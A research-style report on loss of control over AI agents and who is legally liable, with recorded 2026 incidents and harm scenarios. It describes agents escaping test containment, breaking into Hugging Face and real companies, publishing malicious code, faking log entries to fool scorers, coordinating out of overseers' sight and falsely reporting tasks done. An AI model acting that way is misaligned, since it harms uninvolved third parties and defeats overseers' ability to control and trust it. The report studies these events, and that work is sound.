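# Loss of control over AI agents: how widespread economic harm, crime and physical damage could follow, and who would be liable

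## AI agents, loss of control and the law of responsibility

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over many steps, such as buying, writing files or logging in to websites, to reach a goal someone set. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an agent cannot direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent harm. For example, an agent given a lawful task might, without being told to, break into a computer, spend money it was not given or ruin somebody's property. Who bears the loss then depends on rules that judges and legislators mostly made with people and ordinary machines in mind.

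### What makes software an agent

Experts do not agree on a definition of an AI agent, but three features matter most for legal purposes. They come from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recorded the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, some of them employed by AI companies.

Autonomy is how far the software runs without human involvement between the instruction and the outcome. A person may approve each step or only see the result. Planning means the software breaks a goal into smaller tasks, chooses among ways of doing them and tries another way when the first one fails. The power to act comes from tools, which are usually ordinary code. A language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) picks the next step, and a tool carries it out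 by searching the web, changing a database or running a program. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it, whereas an agent may carry out a bad step before anyone has reviewed it.

One anecdote from the Singapore group has all three features. An agent had repaired a fault in a company's software and was about to put the repair into live use. The head of engineering had to approve such changes, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval rule and released the repair without him. Customers pay for agents that can try another route when one is blocked, but here the obstacle was a safeguard.

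### Degrees of lost control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. The smallest is a single occasion on which an agent exceeds its instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines this in a way that an investigator could check against a log. The agent must take an action that its operator has not authorised in the circumstances of that moment, the action must change something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard may interrupt the change. Considering a forbidden act does not count, nor does an attempt that a safeguard blocks. This definition suits legal purposes fairly well, because a person who claims compensation also has to show an actual loss, and because it relies on records rather than the agent's own account. Its weakness is the word "authorised". An instruction to go and earn some money does not list the permitted methods, and two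 honest people could disagree about what they are.

An agent that nobody can stop in time is a more serious problem. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to companies' duties under the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, point out that this description already fits real events, such as a coding agent wiping a live database against explicit instructions. They also distinguish between how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. This distinction matters for compensation because a program that an agent has planted on a stranger's server can go on running, and adding to the loss, after someone has switched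 the agent off.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for the most extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plan on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery, because responders can still act in the first case. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

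Stix and colleagues tried to put the whole range on one scale, according to how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. They call the smallest events "deviation", the middle ones "bounded" and the extinction of humanity "strict" loss of control. The line between deviation and the rest sits at about 1.4 billion dollars, a figure they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. An agent that costs a business half a million would be a mere deviation, however it felt to the business. They searched 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to price, the cheapest of which came to about 30 billion dollars. So the literature on loss of control has concentrated on catastrophes, while most claims that reach a court will probably be far smaller. (The scale is also rougher than it looks, because the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both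 of its axes.)

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to the "setting and getting of goals". On that view, people can lose some control to AI that is far less capable than a superintelligence, which would outperform humans at nearly everything.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to whether agents could escape human direction altogether, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability, because most of the experiments pointed towards the danger but took place in artificial settings. The review covers models released up to mid-2025 and considers only systems that seek power and resist correction.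 It therefore has little bearing on an agent that oversteps once during an errand, which can happen without the agent seeking power.

These definitions also differ over whose control is lost. Uuk and colleagues take the viewpoint of the company that developed the model, whereas *The Missing Boundary* starts from the limits an operator has set. A user can lose control of an agent that another company could still shut down immediately.

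### The chain of actors

IMDA's paper divides the people around an agent into seven types, and a working document in its annex lists what each can and cannot control. For most purposes five roles are enough. The developer trains the AI model the agent runs on. A tool provider supplies what the agent uses to act, such as a connection to a payment service. The operator builds an agent on the model and offers it to others, or runs it for its own purposes; IMDA splits this role into "system provider" and "deployer". The user gives the agent its task. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with its user, operator or developer.

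| Actor | Can control | Cannot control | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and methods, safety tests, built-in limits, stated uses | How others adapt, instruct and use the model | Bad training data, weak filters, poor security |
| Tool provider | How the tool works, who may use it and how often | When an agent calls the tool, and for what | Coding faults, wider access than the task needs |
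| Operator that sells an agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps | How customers rely on the agent, the quality of their data | Flawed design, poor security |
| Operator that runs an agent in its own business | Permissions, human oversight, the jobs it gives the agent | Design flaws in a product it bought, failures of outside tools | Using the agent for the wrong job, failing to monitor it |
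| User | The goal, the limits in the instruction, approvals at set points | Design flaws, failures of outside tools | Skipping a required check, using the agent outside approved uses |
| Third party | Almost nothing; can object or seek a remedy | Every decision in the chain | Giving wrong information to someone whose agent relies on it |

The parties at the top of the table have the most control over the agent's basic behaviour but know the least about the particular job it is doing. A developer can change how a model behaves for everyone but does not know that someone has just connected it to a hospital's records. The user knows this but can change very little. A developer can cut off a customer's access if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. The roles also overlap, since one company may develop a model, build the agent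 and sell it to the public.

### The legal terms

Civil law here means the law that settles disputes between private parties, in which a claimant sues a defendant, usually for money. Under criminal law, the state prosecutes and a court may punish. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that in England a civil claimant typically has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), while a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning intention, knowledge or recklessness, as well as the act itself. One event can lead to both civil and criminal proceedings.

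Companies in the chain use contracts to settle in advance who pays if an agent misbehaves, and the stronger party can often push the risk onto the weaker. But a contract ordinarily binds only the parties who made it, and only they can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. For example, a developer might promise an operator that its model is safe, and the operator might agree in return to cap its claims at a small sum. If the agent deletes a stranger's files, the stranger cannot rely on the promise but is not bound by the cap either.

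Strangers therefore turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed care. The injured person generally has to prove this fault. Under strict liability, even a careful defendant may have to pay, though the claimant must still show that the case falls under a strict rule, for instance because a product was defective, and that this caused the loss. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, suggests that strict liability is useful when it is clear who should answer for a harm but proving carelessness would be too hard for the victim.

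A claimant who wins usually receives damages, a sum meant to return them, as far as money can, to their position before the wrong. A court can also grant an injunction, which orders a person to do something or to stop doing it, and can punish a person who disobeys. But ordering an operator to stop its agent achieves very little if the operator no longer can.

IMDA's group broadly agreed that liability should hold people to account for obligations they took on or faults they committed (accountability), restore victims financially (compensation) and discourage harmful conduct (deterrence). The group's fourth consideration, room for innovation, limits how far the law should pursue the other three. These aims conflict fairly often. For example, making the richest company in the chain pay for everything would help compensate victims, but it would treat a careful company like a careless one, and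 so weaken accountability and perhaps deterrence.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

Only a legal person can be a defendant. Human beings are legal persons, and legislators have made companies legal persons too, but AI systems are not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human being or a company to hold responsible. Legal systems can grant personality more widely, as they have to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and some scholars propose granting it to AI. Today, however, an AI agent has no property from which to pay damages.

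Before today's AI agents existed, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know and control what the machine does. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker can no longer predict its behaviour, even in principle, and nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias concluded that a society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

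The premise about control is debatable. A company that cannot predict an agent's next step still chose to release it and decided how much freedom to give it. Some members of the Singapore group argued that unpredictability is now so well known that everyone who builds or uses agents could be treated as having accepted the risk. Control may also shift to another party in the chain rather than disappear. Interface compares this to British law on self-driving cars, under which responsibility for the driving passes from the person in the seat to the companies behind the car once it drives itself.

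Matthias's conclusion is about when it is fair to blame someone, but a legislature can use strict liability to make a company pay without blaming it. A gap in moral responsibility therefore need not become what the Law Commission calls a "liability gap", a harm for which no person is legally liable. The Commission thinks such gaps are possible but not certain, and adds that many harms leave nobody liable even when no AI is involved.

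English lawyers have since taken a more confident view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement by a panel of legal experts, in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the panel thinks existing law can generally cope. It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reads the statement as saying that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

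That exception brings back much of Matthias's problem. The panel also thinks that developers of general-purpose models are, in most circumstances, less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of them. Many agents are highly autonomous and run on a general-purpose model, so the two tendencies conflict. Where no one was at fault and no strict liability rule applies, the panel says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears the loss.

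## Recorded cases of agents acting beyond what they were told to do

Past incidents matter legally because of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's exception for unforeseeable acts. A company will find it harder to call an act unforeseeable once other agents have done something similar. Most of the well-documented incidents date from 2026 and come from AI developers and official testers, who keep detailed logs and have started to search them. Ordinary users rarely do either, so the incidents they encounter are probably under-represented.

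### Agents in ordinary use

In 2026 an Australian user's agent got him into a fitness class that had sold out. If another customer lost a place as a result, the user was the person best able to report it, but he had little reason to because he got what he wanted. In April a coding agent deleted a company's database. An agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, mined cryptocurrency without being asked to, which costs money in computing power and electricity.

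*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when several people can give them instructions. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, walled off from the researchers' own), an email account, a chat service, a lasting memory and almost unrestricted use of the machine. Each had an owner, the person who had set it up. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents fail, for example by impersonating people, planting instructions in documents and making requests meant to use up the machine's resources.

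The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed confidential information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. They also picked up unsafe practices from other agents. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. An owner who relies on such reports may not discover a problem until after it has caused damage.

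In other attempts, one agent refused to help forge the sender of an email, and another resisted a researcher's manipulation. The study shows that agents can fail in the ways described above, but it was not designed to measure how often, and the researchers were deliberately trying to make them fail. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents often got stuck during set-up and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own, so they are a poor guide to what a more persistent agent would do.

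### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. The research model was responsible for most of what followed. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. The agents were told that any other method would fail. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards against hacking that its products have, to see their full abilities.

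Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents then escaped their containment and reached the internet. They also found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold material about the test, and broke into it.

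The independent evaluator METR gave a second account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The table combines the two accounts.

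| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a request for a missing file in the shared service. Others later find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices some of the messages and forbidden internet use. |
| 26 June | Agents in a security test gain administrator rights over the service. |
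| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy traffic makes the service crash. Staff discover the takeover, revoke credentials and rebuild the service. |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents get back online and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shares them. |
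| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others turn to the attack. |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it. |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems, and a new alert leads staff to start shutting down the tests. |
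| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and then informs the public. |

The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program at Hugging Face to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They ran commands in 41 of the programs that process data for the platform's users, downloaded four private collections of source code, and took some private data and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also involved outsiders, for instance by taking over a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had rented and using it as a base for the attack.

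Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and data on its site. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, and cut off the agents two days after they first ran commands on its systems. Identifying who was responsible took another week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. OpenAI staff had found these in files the agents left behind, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of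 them in response to the attack. A victim without Hugging Face's security team might never have found out whom to ask for compensation.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs or failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first command at Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some signals could have led it to respond earlier, and says the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand in early July how significant the message board was. California has since sued the company over the intrusion.

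### What the agents' reasoning showed

The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, and METR used software to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because many agents had both motives and METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a pass mark, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

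Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. They did not rely on this method because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks and the attack was unnecessary.

Many agents recognised that the intrusion went beyond their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". If a human defendant had written these notes, they would be strong evidence of a guilty mind, but an AI agent cannot be prosecuted. One agent declined to take part, calling the activity malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher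 and ask for access to data. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents also influenced each other through messages. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool. It believes that this habit carried over to improvised channels, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using those channels.

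The agents also learned to fake entries in their own records. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total. The fakes it found were small experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, *The Missing Boundary* defines a loss of control by what an investigator can verify in a log, and these fakes weaken the assumption that the log is reliable. A court would need to know whether the agent had been able to alter it.

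METR's findings call for some caution. It had far too much material to read by hand, so it left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several mistakes in that analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, though the two organisations agreed on its questions. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except in cases it marks.

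It is less certain how likely products on sale are to attack outside systems in this way. OpenAI later repeated the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary experiments, but a reduction is plausible because those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds. A hundredfold reduction may still leave a fair number of incidents if millions of people use the product.

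### What other testers found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at three organisations. Here too the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests had left the connection open.

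In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it identified the system as real at some point but did not stop.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing hidden malicious code in a public software library used by programmers. To open the account it needed, it looked for an email address, then a phone number, and tried unsuccessfully to get money to pay for the number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely tests new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Claude had not identified this company or chosen it as a target. Early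 on, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated.

An unreleased research model carried out the third break-in. After failing to reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and got into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped without being told to.

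The earliest of these events took place in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July, although it could not at first reach one of them. Neither of the other two had noticed anything. The oldest cases therefore went undetected for about three months, and would have gone undetected for longer if OpenAI's trouble had not prompted the search. A later and much larger review brought the count to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

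In July, Anthropic blamed the events mainly on the faulty set-up and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning, meaning that they may have interpreted evidence so as to keep believing in the simulation, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits the facts better, because a false instruction can explain why Opus 4.7 attacked the company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

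In a test of 122 runs with seven models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, counts 19 out-of-scope actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

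In a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), AISI reports that the activity took place on 25–28 July, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI found the problem itself and published its account on 4 August. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute saw signs of possible deception and had not expected behaviour this severe.

The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the same model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is fairly strong evidence that confusion about what was real does not fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked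 more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. A false tip could waste investigators' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person. OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government health site.

### Causes and kinds of harm

The most common cause is an obstacle that the agent tried to get around. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, Anthropic's research model could not reach its target, and the Australian user's class was full. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before they set it. That is sensible for a laboratory, but members of the public usually cannot know in advance whether the errand they give an agent is possible.

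False beliefs contributed to Anthropic's cases and to the Hugging Face case, which involved an imagined check by the scorer. In *Agents of Chaos* and on the message board, agents followed instructions from someone who had no authority to give them. Some agents also tried to get resources nobody had given them, such as cryptocurrency at Alibaba, stolen credentials at Hugging Face and, in Mythos 5's case, money for a phone number.

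People also contributed to many of these events. Someone left an internet connection open, decided to continue a test after an alert, or gave an agent more access than its job required. These human decisions matter most in negligence law because victims can sue the people and companies that made them.

The harm has mostly been to information: stolen credentials, copied code and data, a deleted database, a false report. The victims are also the first to pay for the cleanup. Few of these cases involved theft of money or unauthorised spending, and none involved physical damage or injury.

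That is only weak evidence that agents are physically safe. The tests took place on computers that controlled no machinery, and the developers were searching their records for unauthorised internet access, so they were unlikely to find anything else. The agents at Hugging Face could also have done more damage. One held a key that would have let it restart or delete machines in use, and it wrote in its reasoning that it held back because of the ethical risk.

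## How one agent's fault could become widespread harm

The breach at Hugging Face had limited consequences. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. The damage depends on the agent's mistake, but also on how many other agents make the same mistake, how fast they act, whether they can copy themselves and what they can access.

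### What enlarges the damage

Thousands of customers may run agents on a single model. One employee's bad judgement usually affects one employer, but if a new version of a model is more likely to persist after being told no, every agent that runs on it has the same fault from the same day. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

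Agents would probably fail less uniformly than the computers that crashed in 2024. They have different tasks and instructions, and a fault that appears only when a task is impossible will affect only the users who set impossible tasks. But scattered failures are harder to recognise than the 2024 crashes, which were widely noticed. If agents broke into 400 companies, the break-ins might look like unrelated crimes. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

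A person can veto an agent's next step only if the software waits for an answer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits, and for agents that people keep some control over. But waiting for approval takes time, and saving time is a large part of what customers pay for. The time available to step in also depends on the setting. A trading program can lose large sums in minutes, while even the strongest models need many hours to get through a well-protected network. Someone could step in during those hours if they are watching and understand what they see.

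Agents can also multiply. To copy itself completely, an agent would need its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and powerful computers to run them on. Developers of closed models guard their weights, but anyone can download those of an open model. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that open models are widely thought to trail the best closed ones by three to six months, and that people can sometimes remove their safeguards. An agent can multiply more easily by using a stolen or rented account to start more agents, or by leaving a message that recruits agents already running. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) counts three successive networks of cooperating agents at OpenAI within three months, so removing one network did not prevent the next.

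An agent's access determines what kind of harm it can do. With a payment card it can spend money, and with a brokerage account it can move prices. With access to an industrial controller, a computer that opens valves and runs motors, it can cause physical damage and injure people. An agent can often use one kind of access to gain another, such as by spending money on computing power or using stolen credentials to get into more systems.

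### Economic harm

Automated trading provides the best precedents for how quickly a software fault can cause large losses. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, a technician had copied new trading code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last. Customer orders reaching that server set off a program that Knight no longer used, which kept trading because it did not detect when an order was complete. It made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old program there too.

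In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs from different firms made each other's behaviour worse. The SEC and the futures regulator traced the crash to a fund company's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the price of large American shares, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Share indices fell by a further 5–6% within minutes. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

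A similar chain of events could start with agents that manage people's savings. Suppose that 200,000 small investors use agents built on one model, and an update makes the model more likely to treat news reports as true. Someone then publishes a forged report that a large bank has stopped paying out deposits, and the agents sell the bank's shares. They treat the falling price as confirmation and sell shares in other banks too. Trading firms cannot tell what is happening and withdraw their offers to buy. Lenders then demand more collateral from investors who bought shares with borrowed money, which forces those investors to sell. By the time the bank denies the story, some of its customers have begun to withdraw their deposits.

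This scenario requires agents that are allowed to trade without asking, that together hold enough shares to move the price, and that react alike when buyers are scarce. The developer could stop it early by releasing the update to a small fraction of users first, or the operator could cap how much an agent sells in a day. A broker could reject the orders, and an exchange could halt trading. United States law requires some of these safeguards, but they can still fail. The SEC already required brokers to have controls against runaway orders when Knight's program ran, and it later fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule.

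Knight's failure differs from what could happen with an agent in several ways. Knight's program repeated one error on stock exchanges, and an engineer could find the faulty code. An agent may look for another way to sell if it finds an exchange closed. Knight also bore most of the loss itself, which gave it a strong reason to prevent the fault, whereas a straying agent may mostly harm people unconnected to its operator. And exchanges can pause a market or cancel trades, but nobody can do either across the whole internet.

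### Crime

Crime could follow, for example, if a small company asks its agent to test some software by Monday but gives it too small a computing budget for the job. The first three steps in the table resemble what agents did in the 2026 tests.

| Step | What it needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs out of computing power and looks for more without asking | A persistent model that treats the budget as an obstacle | The developer, through training and filters; the operator, by making the agent ask |
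| It publishes a software package with hidden malicious code | An account at a public software library and the skill to write the code | The library, by checking identities and scanning packages |
| The package runs on strangers' computers and collects login credentials | Programmers who install new packages unchecked | The programmers; security companies that test packages |
| The agent rents servers in the victims' names and starts more agents, which share the credentials | Accounts without a second login check, and continued access to a model | The cloud company; the developer, unless the agents run on a downloaded model |
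| Some of the new agents turn to payment fraud, or pay people to open accounts for them | A way to turn credentials into money | Banks, payment companies and the police |

If each of five barriers in this chain independently stopped nine attempts out of ten, only one attempt in 100,000 would get through them all. But agents that share a fault make many attempts, and agents that share messages can tell one another which attempts worked. The barriers would then no longer be independent, and the share of attempts that get through could be much higher.

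Developers' filters also vary in what they are meant to catch. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests that used known tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In this scenario, however, the company only wants its software tested, and the agent comes up with the crime by itself. A filter therefore has to recognise the agent's own actions as an attack, which is a different task from recognising a bad request.

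### Physical damage

An agent can cause physical damage using only the access it was given. Suppose a property company lets an agent run the heating in 3,000 flats and tells it to cut the energy bill. After an update, the agent starts to treat any flat with no recorded movement as empty. During a weekend of hard frost, it turns off the heating in several hundred flats. Some have tenants who are ill in bed. Others really are empty, so nobody notices that their pipes have frozen. On Monday the pipes thaw and burst, and water floods the flats below.

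The agent here has permission to change the settings, so good computer security would not help. The damage also requires severe cold, heating controls that accept any value, and a weekend without anyone on duty. A simple thermostat that turns on the heating at five degrees, whatever the agent has set, would prevent nearly all of the damage. The company could also try the update in one building first, or give tenants a switch that overrides the agent.

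Agents could also reach machinery by breaking in, which requires a route from the internet to the controls. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, advises organisations to assume that someone will get into their systems. It also advises them to avoid exposing systems to the internet wherever possible, especially those connected with operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment).

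An accident involving a driverless car showed how one fault can exist in a whole fleet of machines. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to seven miles an hour. Cruise's recall covered the software of 950 vehicles. All of them could have failed in the same way, but only one met the rare circumstances that triggered the fault. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident, and within days the company stopped its driverless service across the country.

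Regulators would find it harder to take a fleet of agents out of service than a fleet of cars. Cruise needed a permit, owned its cars and knew where each one was. An agent's operator may not know what its customers have connected the agent to, and a user needs no permit to connect one to a heating system. A car can also do only a few things, so engineers can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. On the other hand, a car is dangerous whenever it moves, while most agents are never connected to anything that could injure a person.

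### What current agents can do

The crime scenario and the riskier routes to physical damage depend on whether agents can break into protected systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. According to AISI's trends report, the early ranges were small, undefended networks, and the model started inside them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the number of steps in each. The table also includes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, whose results it published on 1 December 2026.

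| Range | Simulated target | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

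Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models had to obtain the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models worked without human help and found routes the designers had not put there. They received only the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments and built their own tools. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Those costs would be unlikely to stop an agent that could use someone's credit card.

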